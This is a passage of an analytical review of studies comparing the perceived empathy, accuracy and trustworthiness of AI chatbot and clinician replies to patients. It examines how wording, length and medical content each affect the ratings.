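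Goodman's team gave GPT-4 the same hospital discharge documents and instructions several times. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the patient's history they emphasised. The summaries also changed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. In another case, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever", which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia.

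The examples mostly involve selection and error, not tone. The added fever is wrong, so a careful accuracy check should catch it. The differences in emphasis better support Goodman and her colleagues, because summaries with no false statements could still draw a doctor's attention to different things. They did not measure whether this changed doctors' decisions, and called for clinical studies to find out.

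### Sound advice that people reject

Correct advice does little good if the patient ignores it. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this problem in Bangalore, India, where many patients are used to doctors who prescribe more than clinical guidelines recommend. They worked with two local physicians to write chatbot conversations about an adult with a cold, a toddler with viral diarrhoea and a young woman with tension headaches.

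In the first phase, 100 adults who worked or studied at a large institution compared two chatbots that asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One then gave advice that followed guidelines, such as rest, fluids and steam inhalation for the cold, with paracetamol if the fever rose. The other prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic, an antidiarrhoeal drug unsuitable for a toddler, or an injection for the headache. Participants said which chatbot's advice they would accept.

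Fifty-four percent of participants preferred the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three comparisons. Raghunath and colleagues write that a majority rejected the guideline-based advice, but a 54 to 46 split could easily be due to chance. The difference by education was much clearer. Among participants with at least a bachelor's degree, 64% chose the guideline-based chatbot overall, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12.

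Many of those who rejected the sound advice thought it amounted to doing nothing. "We can take rest by ourselves", one said, and asked why anyone would take time off work to hear that from a doctor. Another called the guideline-based chatbot "too passive". One participant described the overprescribing chatbot as "more empathetic", although the researchers had made the two chatbots equivalent apart from the treatment. That person seems to have seen a prescription as a sign of care. This is some evidence against the theory that readers judge empathy only by tone, and it suggests that worse advice can get a higher empathy rating.

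In the second phase, a new group of 100 people compared the overprescribing chatbot with one that gave the guideline-based advice and a short explanation. For the cold, the second chatbot explained that the recommended treatment was preferable to antibiotics, which treat bacterial infections. For the diarrhoea, it acknowledged that a drug could stop the symptoms quickly but said doctors don't recommend it for children under two. This time, 85% preferred the chatbot with the sound advice, and preferences shifted among both more and less educated participants.

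An increase from 46% to 85% is large for a sentence or two of explanation, but the explanations changed more than style. They added medical facts, and participants learned from them what was wrong with the other chatbot's prescription while looking at both conversations. A patient who reads only one reply could not make that comparison. Participants were also judging a fictional case, which is easier than going without a drug when you are ill. Isolating the effect of framing would have required a third version that acknowledged the patient's expectations but added no new facts.

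The added sentences explained why the advice differed from what people expected, much as practitioners in most of the empathy trials learned to explain a treatment. None of them offered sympathy or validated anyone's feelings. If good wording helps patients mainly by giving reasons, an evaluation that rewards apologies and kind adjectives will reward the wrong thing.

Participants also disagreed about what good wording was. Some liked the explanation because they could check it. Others preferred the overprescribing chatbot's brevity, which reminded them of a real doctor, and one praised it as "short and crisp". In the first phase, one participant found the guideline-based chatbot less believable because it offered the patient options, which many guides to patient-centred care would recommend.

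Patients and doctors may differ in a similar way over what empathy means. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* cites studies in which researchers asked both groups to define clinical empathy. Lay people were more likely to describe the overall quality of the relationship, and physicians put relatively more emphasis on their own emotional experience. A single paragraph from a stranger offers little evidence of either. When lay raters score such a paragraph for empathy, they may be judging the relationship they imagine having with its author.

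### Whether the benefits carry over to a machine's text

Most of this evidence comes from people who could hear a clinician's voice and usually see the clinician's face. A written reply offers neither, so the same words could have less effect. But *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of AI-generated medical advice, argues that wording and sequence have to convey almost all of the empathy in text consultations because there is no voice or face. On that reasoning, wording should matter more in text, even if the total benefit is smaller.

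Telephone consultations partly test this view because they remove body language but keep the voice. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* compared enablement, which is how able patients feel to understand and cope with their illness, between patients who gave their GP high and low scores on the CARE scale. The odds of a good enablement result were 6.4 times as high in the top third for CARE scores as in the bottom third by telephone, and 6.2 times as high face to face. Not seeing the doctor therefore seems to have made little difference to the association. But the same patients rated both the doctor and the outcome, so a halo effect could have produced much of the association in both settings.

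A deeper objection is that a machine has no feelings to express. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made this case in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her two main reasons. The first is that people who learn that a machine wrote a sympathetic message can no longer believe that anyone shares their pain. The second is that human empathy is valuable partly because it is limited and takes effort. Receiving it therefore shows that you matter to someone, whereas a program can produce sympathy for everyone without emotional effort.

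*In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 essay by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, sets aside whether a machine can have empathy and argues that its expressions of empathy can make people feel heard and cared for. Chatbots don't tire, and in informal tests by Inzlicht and colleagues, ChatGPT expressed empathy equally for different groups, which people often fail to do. The essay also cites evidence that people feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

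They concede, though, that most studies have asked bystanders rather than recipients, and that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them. They also accept that unlimited sympathy from AI could make ordinary human sympathy seem inadequate, or encourage harmful behaviour by validating it. And they consider it dishonest and manipulative to use empathic AI without telling people that it is AI.

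That last concession matters for evaluation because most comparisons of chatbots and clinicians hide the source of each reply, whereas an honest hospital would disclose it to patients. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), Perry later helped lead the nine studies of source labels. Their results suggest that a high score in a blinded comparison may overstate how caring the same message will seem to a patient who knows its source.

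Tagesson and Stenseke reply that attitudes to machines can change, and that a recipient's attitude doesn't determine the value of empathy. Some people distrust psychologists and refuse therapy that would help them, but that doesn't make therapy worthless. The comparison works better for advice than for comfort. Therapy can teach someone a useful skill despite their doubts, but a message meant only to make someone feel less alone fails if it doesn't have that effect.

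How much the source matters also depends on the kind of empathy a message expresses. In an experiment described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, researchers prompted an AI to emphasise different kinds of empathy. Participants rated replies that showed understanding of someone's situation almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but they rated replies that expressed shared feelings or care as more empathic when these were labelled as human.

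Perry's objection therefore seems to apply much more to some stylistic cues than to others. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" depends on the reader believing that someone is sorry. But a patient can benefit from an explanation of why antibiotics won't cure a cold, or from the choice of "has dementia" over "suffers from dementia", without believing that the author feels anything.

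## The view that readers respond to medical substance

A rival view is that readers judge a medical text mainly by its substance, meaning whether the advice is right, complete and suited to the patient. If so, chatbots have scored well because they gave good answers to fairly simple questions, and a kind tone would not make up for a poor answer. The best evidence for this view comes from comparisons in which AI replies were rated no better than the replies they were compared with. But most of this evidence concerns which reply people prefer or trust, and substance could affect preference and trust without affecting how empathetic people find a reply.

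### A specialist drug service against ChatGPT

The most one-sided result against a chatbot comes from a study at Hannover Medical School in Germany, where a drug information centre answers clinicians' questions about medicines. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used 70 consecutive questions the centre received between June and October 2023. Physicians sent 68 of them, and most were about whether a particular patient could safely take a drug or combine it with others. The centre's staff had drafted each answer, and a senior physician had approved it. The researchers put the same questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5.

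Three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience then read both answers to each question, without labels.

| | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the physicians' answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found a factual error in the physicians' answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Median information quality, physicians / chatbot (out of 5) | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 2 |
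| Median language quality, physicians / chatbot (out of 5) | 5 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 3 |

The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians', and their language was nearly as good, but neither helped much. ChatGPT made some alarming errors, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative. The worst faults in the physicians' answers were omissions, such as not mentioning that aspirin and the blood thinner tinzaparin together increase the risk of bleeding.

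The three doctors agreed far less about which answers contained factual errors than about which answers were better. Krichevsky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.94 for preference and 0.79 for information quality, but only 0.49 for factual errors, well below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The most experienced doctor found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers and the doctor with four years' experience found them in 23, so they disagreed about at least 16 answers. The error rates in the table therefore reflect each doctor's judgment, and the true rate is unknown.

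Errors also can't explain all the doctors' preferences. The least experienced doctor preferred the physicians' answer to 69 questions but found errors in only 32 of the chatbot's answers, so for at least 37 questions this doctor preferred the physicians' answer without having found an error in the chatbot's. The physicians' answers may have been more complete or more useful, which would still count as substance. But the three doctors, who all coauthored the study, recognised the chatbot's text in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 pairs, so distrust of AI could also have influenced them.

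Nobody in the study rated empathy, and a doctor asking about a drug interaction is not looking for comfort. The study shows that professionals can reject long, fluent text in a field they know, but it provides little evidence of how patients judge whether a message is caring.

### One chatbot, two kinds of question

Patients did rate the replies in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China, then gave GPT-4 the patients' messages without the doctors' replies. In 2,364 consultations, which the researchers called patient education, patients wanted a symptom or test result explained. In the other 1,893, they wanted help with a treatment decision.

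Two members of a panel of 20 cancer patients rated each pair of replies, as did a panel of three oncologists. The empathy averages below treat the five possible ratings as numbers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| | Education: physicians | Education: GPT-4 | Decisions: physicians | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
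| Patients: at least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: average empathy | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.94 | 2.56 |
| Oncologists: fully accurate | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| Oncologists: fully complete | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Oncologists: average empathy | 2.48 | 4.01 | 3.13 | 3.43 |

The patients trusted the physicians' and GPT-4's replies equally on education questions. On treatment decisions, they found nearly all the physicians' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only half of GPT-4's.

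The empathy ratings also varied with the type of question. Patients rated GPT-4 almost level with the physicians on education questions but 1.37 points behind on treatment decisions. Oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic on both, but its lead fell from 1.53 points on education questions to 0.31 on treatment decisions. In both panels, GPT-4 lost between 1.2 and 1.3 points relative to the physicians when the question was about treatment.

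This is some of the best evidence that substance affects perceived empathy, because the same model wrote all the AI replies. If the model's usual tone had determined the ratings, they should not have varied so much with the type of question. But the tone may also have varied with the question. A chatbot may hedge more when it has to recommend a cancer treatment, and doctors may write more warmly when a patient faces a hard choice.

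Factual accuracy probably does not explain the patients' responses. On treatment decisions, the oncologists judged 98.0% of the physicians' replies and 96.9% of GPT-4's to be fully accurate. This difference of about one percentage point is far too small to explain a 43-point gap in trust. The accuracy gap was wider on education questions, where the patients saw no difference in trustworthiness. Bai and colleagues report that accuracy differed significantly on decisions (p < 0.001) but not on education (p = 0.39). However, an ordinary chi-square test on their published counts gives the opposite result, with p below 0.001 for education and about 0.09 for decisions.

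A more likely explanation is how well the advice suited the person asking. Many of the physicians were writing to existing patients, who often leave out their medical history because their doctor already knows it. When such a patient mentions nausea and a poor appetite, the doctor will consider whether chemotherapy is the cause, while the chatbot may only suggest a change of diet. In one case, a patient who had had breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed it to the muscles or joints. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. People with cancer could plausibly notice that a reply ignores their cancer, even if they can't check the reply's facts.

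### When the more useful reply is not the kinder one

Readers can also prefer one reply while finding another more empathetic. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three senior physicians compared answers to 239 questions about autism from a Chinese consultation website. They chose the website physicians' answer most often, in 46.9% of evaluations, followed by GPT-4's in 34.9% and that of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, in 18.3%. They rated GPT-4's answers more empathetic than the website physicians' (3.64 versus 3.13 out of 5) but less useful (3.40 versus 3.54). The scores for correctness did not differ significantly.

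These raters seem to have cared more about usefulness than empathy when choosing the best answer, which supports the view that substance drives preference. Substance does not seem to drive empathy ratings in the same way, since the more useful answers scored lower on empathy.

The two dermatology studies that favored clinicians over chatbots, which Howcroft and colleagues reported as exceptions in their review, are weaker evidence for this view than they first appear. In *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions*, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) took 31 patient messages from medical records, each with a reply from the patient's own dermatologist, and had GPT-3.5 answer the same messages. Ten blinded reviewers, seven of them physicians, strongly preferred the dermatologists' replies. The reviewers also rated accuracy and thoroughness,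 but the significant differences that the researchers highlight are in readability and empathy. The reviewers may therefore have preferred the dermatologists' replies as much for how they were written as for their medical content.

In the other dermatology study, *Conversational AI in health* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues had 18 people with skin problems chat with what they believed was an AI. Ten were actually talking to a dermatologist, and eight to Google's Med-PaLM 2, while a dermatologist checked its messages and could edit them. The researchers measured expressed empathy by counting empathic phrases, but nobody rated how empathetic the messages seemed. The dermatologists expressed appreciation significantly more often. Participants' worries about their skin eased in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The researchers had not designed the study to find out whether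 the dermatologists or the AI did better, and they had not told the model to write with empathy.

### Who the chatbot is up against

Several features recur in the comparisons that chatbots lost, but none appears in all of them. Some used models that are now very old, but a weak model is not enough to explain a defeat. GPT-3.5 lost in Hannover and in the dermatology messages, yet it won easily in the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. The type of question also matters, as the cancer study shows. So does the clinician's knowledge of the patient, but in the only other study in the review by Howcroft and colleagues where clinicians wrote to their own patients, GPT-4's replies still scored 0.48 standard deviations higher for empathy.

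The remaining difference is that the human competitors, the Hannover staff, typically spent between 30 minutes and two hours on an answer. Few clinicians could spend that long on a message, so the staff's win over ChatGPT is weak evidence that clinicians in an ordinary clinic would also beat it. Even among services like this one, results are mixed. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a study of a similar service in Denmark, where evaluators rated GPT-3.5's answers as equal to or better than the physicians' for 39 of 49 questions, and GPT-4's for 48. The evaluators were neither blinded nor independent.

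Physicians on a public forum are a poor stand-in for a patient's own doctor. They don't have the patient's records, can't examine the patient or order a test, and have no continuing responsibility for what happens next. A patient's own doctor can write "stop the new tablets and come in on Monday" because both people know which tablets are meant. Forum replies set such a low standard that *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* presents its Reddit replies only as examples of publicly available answers, not as a benchmark of physicians' performance. The researchers did not know the physicians' specialties or experience, and had not checked their credentials themselves.

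When outsiders rate messages from a patient's own doctor, they don't see what the two have already discussed. Bai and colleagues suggest that some of the oncologists may already have given reassurance and lifestyle advice in person, and so left it out of their messages. A message that the patient would read as part of a longer conversation would then seem curt to an outsider. Comparisons that use outside raters may therefore underrate doctors who know their patients well.

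Hospital trials of AI drafts in existing message systems are a more realistic test, because a clinician who knows the patient decides whether to send each draft. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in these pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them first. This fits the idea that people who know a case fully find AI text lacking in substance, although clinicians may also edit a draft because it is too long or doesn't sound like them. But in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, physicians with different levels of experience and from several parts of the world ranked answers from GPT-4 and Meta AI above those written by other physicians.

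All these studies, like the forum study, compared whole texts, so their results can't show that content alone changed the ratings. Experiments with deliberately inaccurate answers come closer to testing that.

### Results with newer models

Results for newer models also seem to depend on which humans they are compared with. GPT-5 did much better than physicians on Reddit in the OMNI study, but it scored lower for empathy than hospital doctors in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* (Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues, 2025). At an emergency eye clinic in Split, Croatia, 129 patients each read two versions of their discharge instructions, in random order and without being told who had written them. One was the treating doctor's routine text, and the other was GPT-5's version of the same facts, written from a short summary of the doctor's note.

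The patients rated the doctors' texts 4.30 out of 5 for empathy on average and GPT-5's 3.97, a difference of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.44). Ratings of clarity, usefulness and trust did not differ significantly. Forty-seven patients preferred the doctor's text, 43 preferred GPT-5's and 39 had no preference.

Differences in medical advice are unlikely to explain the doctors' higher score, even though the doctors had examined the patients and GPT-5 had not. Samardzic and colleagues put both texts into the same layout, aimed for a similar length and told GPT-5 not to add any diagnosis, test or treatment, so the main facts were the same. The doctors' wording is a more likely explanation, although their notes may also have included personal details that were missing from GPT-5's summary.

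## Whether wording, length or content earns the higher rating

Few comparisons isolate wording as well as the one at the eye clinic in Split. A chatbot's reply is usually longer and more clearly structured than a clinician's, and it usually contains more information and more sympathetic phrases. Any of these differences could raise its rating.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of wording, length and content by classifying what each reply contains, limiting the chatbot's word count and, in a few cases, changing a text's tone while keeping its facts the same. Changing only the tone gives the clearest answer, but most of the evidence comes from the other two methods.

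### Thirteen features of the forum replies

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports the most detailed coding, using replies from the forum study by Ayers and colleagues. Mollie Ruben, Danielle Blanch-Hartigan and Judith Hall randomly selected 65 of the study's 195 questions, each with its physician's reply and ChatGPT's. They left out replies that asked the patient for more information.

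The researchers recruited 2,484 people in the United States online and kept the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered who had supposedly written the reply and could summarise the patient's question. Each participant read one question and one reply while imagining they were the patient, then rated the reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, quality, trust, how good it was and how much they would like a doctor to answer them that way.

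ChatGPT's replies were again rated more empathetic than physicians' replies. Among participants who believed a physician had written the reply, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy and the physicians' averaged 2.58. Among those who believed a chatbot had written it, the averages were 3.30 and 2.33. The paper also gives overall averages of 3.25 and 2.60, which are hard to reconcile with these figures because both of ChatGPT's group averages are above 3.25. ChatGPT scored higher either way, but its lead is about one point in the group averages and about two-thirds of a point in the overall averages.

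Separately, eleven research assistants scored 13 features of the replies on a three-point scale, from not present to very present. Five or six of them scored each reply, without knowing who had written it or what the study was about.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
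| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |
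| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

A positive effect size means that ChatGPT's replies had more of the feature. Each effect size is the average difference between the two replies to a question, divided by the spread of those differences. Howcroft and colleagues calculated their standardised mean difference in another way, so these effect sizes cannot be compared with their 0.87.

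The most obviously sympathetic phrases account for a modest part of the difference between ChatGPT's replies and the physicians'. Validation, praise and reassurance have effect sizes between 0.44 and 0.79, whereas listening, collaborative language, follow-up and structure are all at 1.38 or more. ChatGPT's replies also contained much more biomedical information (d = 1.28), so the replies differed in content as well as wording. Encouraging follow-up is also partly clinical content, since it tells the patient what to do next. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, probably because the physicians wrote so much less.

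Some features are hard to classify as either style or content. In one exchange printed in the paper, a 28-year-old with a possible narrowing of the aorta had read that people who go without treatment in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician and ChatGPT both began with sympathy. The physician then explained that the figure described people who never get treatment, and added, "YOU are not a statistic." ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable, defined the condition and explained that the outlook depended on its severity, but never mentioned the figure that had caused the panic. Removing the medical fact from the physician's reply would also remove the reassurance.

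Ruben and colleagues next looked for features associated with higher empathy ratings. They analysed ChatGPT's and the physicians' replies separately, using principal components analysis to group features that tended to occur together. For ChatGPT's replies, ratings rose with a "relationship-oriented" group, which included validation, reassurance, listening and praise, and with a "conscientious" group, made up of collaborative language and a lack of hurry. For the physicians' replies, ratings rose with a similar relationship-oriented group and with one that combined clear structure and encouragement to follow up.

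A "technical" group of features, which combined biomedical information with jargon, did not significantly predict empathy for either source. This is good evidence for the view that readers judge empathy by tone, but it has gaps. Information might raise ratings while jargon lowers them, and combining the two would then hide both effects. The coders recorded how much biomedical information each reply gave, but nobody checked whether it was correct or relevant to the patient.

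The groups of features explained 62% of the variance in empathy ratings for the physicians' replies but only 22% for ChatGPT's. This may be partly because the ratings of ChatGPT's replies varied less. Among participants who believed a physician was the author, their standard deviation was 0.51, compared with 0.73 for the physicians' replies. Each reply had only about 11 raters, so chance disagreement among them could account for much of such a small variation.

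ChatGPT's validation scores varied more from reply to reply than the physicians' did (standard deviations of 0.81 and 0.45), so a lack of variation does not explain the lower figure. Perhaps a validating sentence makes a curt reply seem much kinder but adds little to one that already seems kind.

These analyses can't explain why ChatGPT's replies were rated higher than the physicians', because each compares replies only with others from the same source. The 13 features also did not include word count.

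Ratings of quality, trust, liking and goodness followed the same pattern as empathy. Among participants who believed they were reading a physician's reply, ChatGPT's replies averaged 4.19 for quality and 3.94 for trust, compared with 3.22 and 3.12 for the physicians'. As in the original forum study, this pattern could reflect a halo effect or replies that really were better in several ways. Having different people rate empathy and quality would at least stop one rating from influencing the other.

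### A template for sympathetic replies

Language models also tend to put sympathetic phrases in a predictable order. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of supportive replies into ten tactics. Seven of them appear in the pattern they found, each with its own letter:

- X, emotional expression: the writer's own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that"
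- P, paraphrasing: restating what the person wrote
- V, validation: treating the person's feelings as normal or reasonable
- E, empowerment: praising the person's character or abilities
- R, reappraisal: offering a different way to see the situation
- A, advice: suggesting something to do
- I, information: giving facts or resources

The other three are asking questions, offering personal help and self-disclosure, which means sharing a similar experience of one's own.

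The researchers' first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support over relationships, work, travel or mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies as if they were close friends of the posters. GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 together wrote 303 replies. Trained raters marked the tactic in each phrase with a letter, so that each reply became a string of letters. Consecutive uses of the same tactic counted as one.

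To describe the strings, Gueorguieva and colleagues used regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. Their pattern starts like this:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The caret marks the start of the reply. Square brackets hold alternatives, a question mark makes an item optional, and a plus sign means one or more. A matching reply may open with an emotional expression, but it must then paraphrase or validate at least once. It may add a second emotional expression or some empowerment before it moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing. The full pattern continues with two rounds of `[VXER]+[AIP]+`, which alternate comfort with practical help. A reply also matches if it completes a shorter version of the pattern and stops there.

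An invented reply to someone whose heart has been racing since they started using a new inhaler shows how this works.

| Sentence | Tactic | Part of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry you've had such a worrying week. | Emotional expression (X) | `X?` |
| Your heart has been racing since you started the new inhaler. | Paraphrasing (P) | `[PV]+` |
| It makes sense that this has frightened you. | Validation (V) | `[PV]+` |
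| You've done well to keep track of it. | Empowerment (E) | `[XE]?` |
| Salbutamol, the drug in many reliever inhalers, can speed up the heart for a short time. | Information (I) | `[AIP]+` |
| Ask your doctor or pharmacist this week whether your dose is right. | Advice (A) | `[AIP]+` |
| Many people feel uneasy when a medicine has an unexpected effect. | Validation (V) | `[VXER]+` |
| If you faint or have chest pain, call an ambulance. | Advice (A) | `[AIP]+` |

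The string is XPVEIAVA, which matches the pattern with one round of the repeating part. Changing "can speed up the heart" to "cannot speed up the heart" would make the reply false without changing the string. Deleting the five sentences that contain no medical information or advice would keep all the clinical content but reduce the string to IA, because the two pieces of advice would then be adjacent and count once. IA doesn't match, since the pattern requires some paraphrasing or validation first. The pattern therefore describes a reply's style and can't be used to distinguish a safe answer from a dangerous one.

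The full pattern matched 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama's and 90% of Qwen's, but only 40% of the human replies. When a model's reply matched, the pattern covered 85% to 92% of it on average. A separate group of 500 people rated the replies for empathy without knowing who had written them. The three models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, and the human replies averaged 3.71.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is one reason for the models' higher ratings. That is plausible, but they describe the models' language without testing its effect on ratings. An easy test would be to compare the human replies with each other. If the template raises ratings, the 40% of human replies that fit it should score higher than the other 60%.

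A second study, of 1,000 more posts, gives some reason for doubt. The researchers compared replies from newer versions of the three models with each post's most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words. The pattern matched between 60% and 83% of the models' replies but only 6% of the comments. Reddit's readers evidently liked these comments, although people can upvote for humour or good advice as well as empathy. In 68% of the comments, the commenter described a similar experience, which no model had done in the first study.

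Nobody in these studies was asking for medical advice, and in the first one the researchers prompted the models to be empathetic. But Burns and colleagues saw a similar structure when they asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 health questions with no special instructions. The chatbots usually opened by acknowledging the person's situation and closed with a summary and another emotional appeal.

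Rating studies may also miss a weakness of this style. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that readers may not notice the template at first but are likely to after several exchanges. A patient who receives a dozen such messages during treatment could find the twelfth much less caring than the first.

### How much of the lead is length

Length is a simpler explanation for higher empathy ratings than tone, because a longer reply can look as if it took more effort. In *Empathy AI in healthcare*, participants typically rated longer replies as more compassionate.

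*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, 2024) examined the effect of length more closely, comparing GPT-4's answers to complaint emails with those written by a hospital's patient relations staff. GPT-4's answers averaged 238 words and the staff's averaged 76. The 188 respondents, most of them health workers, gave GPT-4 a median empathy score of 8 out of 10 and the staff 4.

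Across all the replies, each extra word went with an increase of 0.015 to 0.019 points on the study's four scales. At that rate, the 162-word gap would account for 2.4 to 3.1 points, more than half of the difference in empathy. But GPT-4's replies were both longer and rated higher, so this estimate also includes the effect of anything else GPT-4 did better. When Yong analysed the two sources separately, scores rose with length only in the staff's replies, while GPT-4's scores were high at any length.

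A more direct approach is to make the chatbot write less. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) gave three chatbots 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and asked them to keep each answer to 125 words, the physicians' average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, while Claude usually ran 60 or 70 words over. Six cancer and palliative care specialists then rated the replies, with three scoring each one.

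The first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues offers a useful comparison, because its human writers had no word limit and wrote at length.

| Study | Author of the replies | Average words | Average empathy (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| | GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| | Claude | 198 | 3.62 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | People with psychology backgrounds | 234 | 3.71 |
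| | GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 |
| | Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 |

A chatbot doesn't need to write more than a person to seem more empathetic. In the study of emotional support, Llama's replies were 87 words shorter than the human ones and scored 0.43 points higher. They also scored about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's, which were much longer. In the cancer study, GPT-3.5's replies were only 11 words longer on average than the physicians' and scored 0.74 points higher.

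The cancer study does not fully control for length. The physicians' replies varied much more in length than the chatbots', as the confidence intervals for the averages show (108 to 142 words for physicians, 139 to 142 for GPT-4). Raters could therefore have compared a physician's two-line reply with a 140-word reply from GPT-4. Pairing replies of equal length would have been a stricter test.

The specialists also scored medical accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and the physicians did not differ significantly (3.31 and 3.16). Because their replies were similar in accuracy and average length, wording becomes a more likely reason for GPT-3.5's higher empathy ratings. But the specialists found GPT-3.5's replies more complete, which could also explain the difference.

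In the same study, the specialists rated GPT-3.5's replies as more readable than the physicians', 3.42 to 3.07. But by a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the physicians' replies were easier to read, at about a tenth-grade level compared with a twelfth-grade level for GPT-3.5's. This looks like a halo effect, in which the specialists were generous to replies they already liked, but they may have been reacting to the spelling mistakes and informal grammar of forum posts, which the formula doesn't measure.

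In *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*, Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) put ten questions to plastic surgeons, advanced practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners) and two versions of ChatGPT. They also asked the chatbots for brief answers to compare with their ordinary ones. Medical students' empathy ratings averaged 2.9 for all the chatbot replies combined and 2.0 for the clinicians' replies. Surgeons' accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the clinicians' replies (4.3) and the brief chatbot replies (4.6).

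The journal abstract gives no separate empathy score for the brief replies. In a conference abstract on the same work, Soroudi reports a score of 2.875 for them, which would mean that brevity did not lower the chatbots' empathy score. But that abstract gives the same score and standard deviation for all the chatbot replies, so one of the two scores may be a misprint. The result would be tentative anyway, because there were only ten questions.

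Length probably matters most when a reply is very short. A 40-word reply to a complaint may leave half of what the person wrote unaddressed, and another 40 words can cover the rest. This would explain why word count predicted scores for the hospital staff but not for GPT-4. The cancer study fits this explanation less well, because longer replies tended to score higher for empathy both among the physicians' replies, as expected, and among Claude's, which were already the longest.

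### Emotional and positive wording

The emotional content of the replies might explain any part of the lead that length doesn't. Burns and colleagues classified each sentence of the physicians' and chatbots' health answers as neutral or as expressing anger, compassion, fear, guilt, hope or sadness. Neutral was the most common category in all 100 of the physicians' replies and in 99 from each chatbot, so most of what the chatbots wrote was plain information too.

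The replies differed in their second- and third-ranked categories. Compassion ranked second in 80 of ChatGPT's replies, 57 of the physicians' and 51 of Gemini's. It was among the top three in all 100 of ChatGPT's replies, 82 of Gemini's and 74 of the physicians'.

Burns and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots and physicians did not differ significantly in the amount of compassion, and that the chatbots' advantage lies in how they express it. Their analysis of second place left out 13 questions because the physician's reply to each was entirely neutral. The exclusion had a statistical reason, but it removed the cases in which physicians had shown the least emotion.

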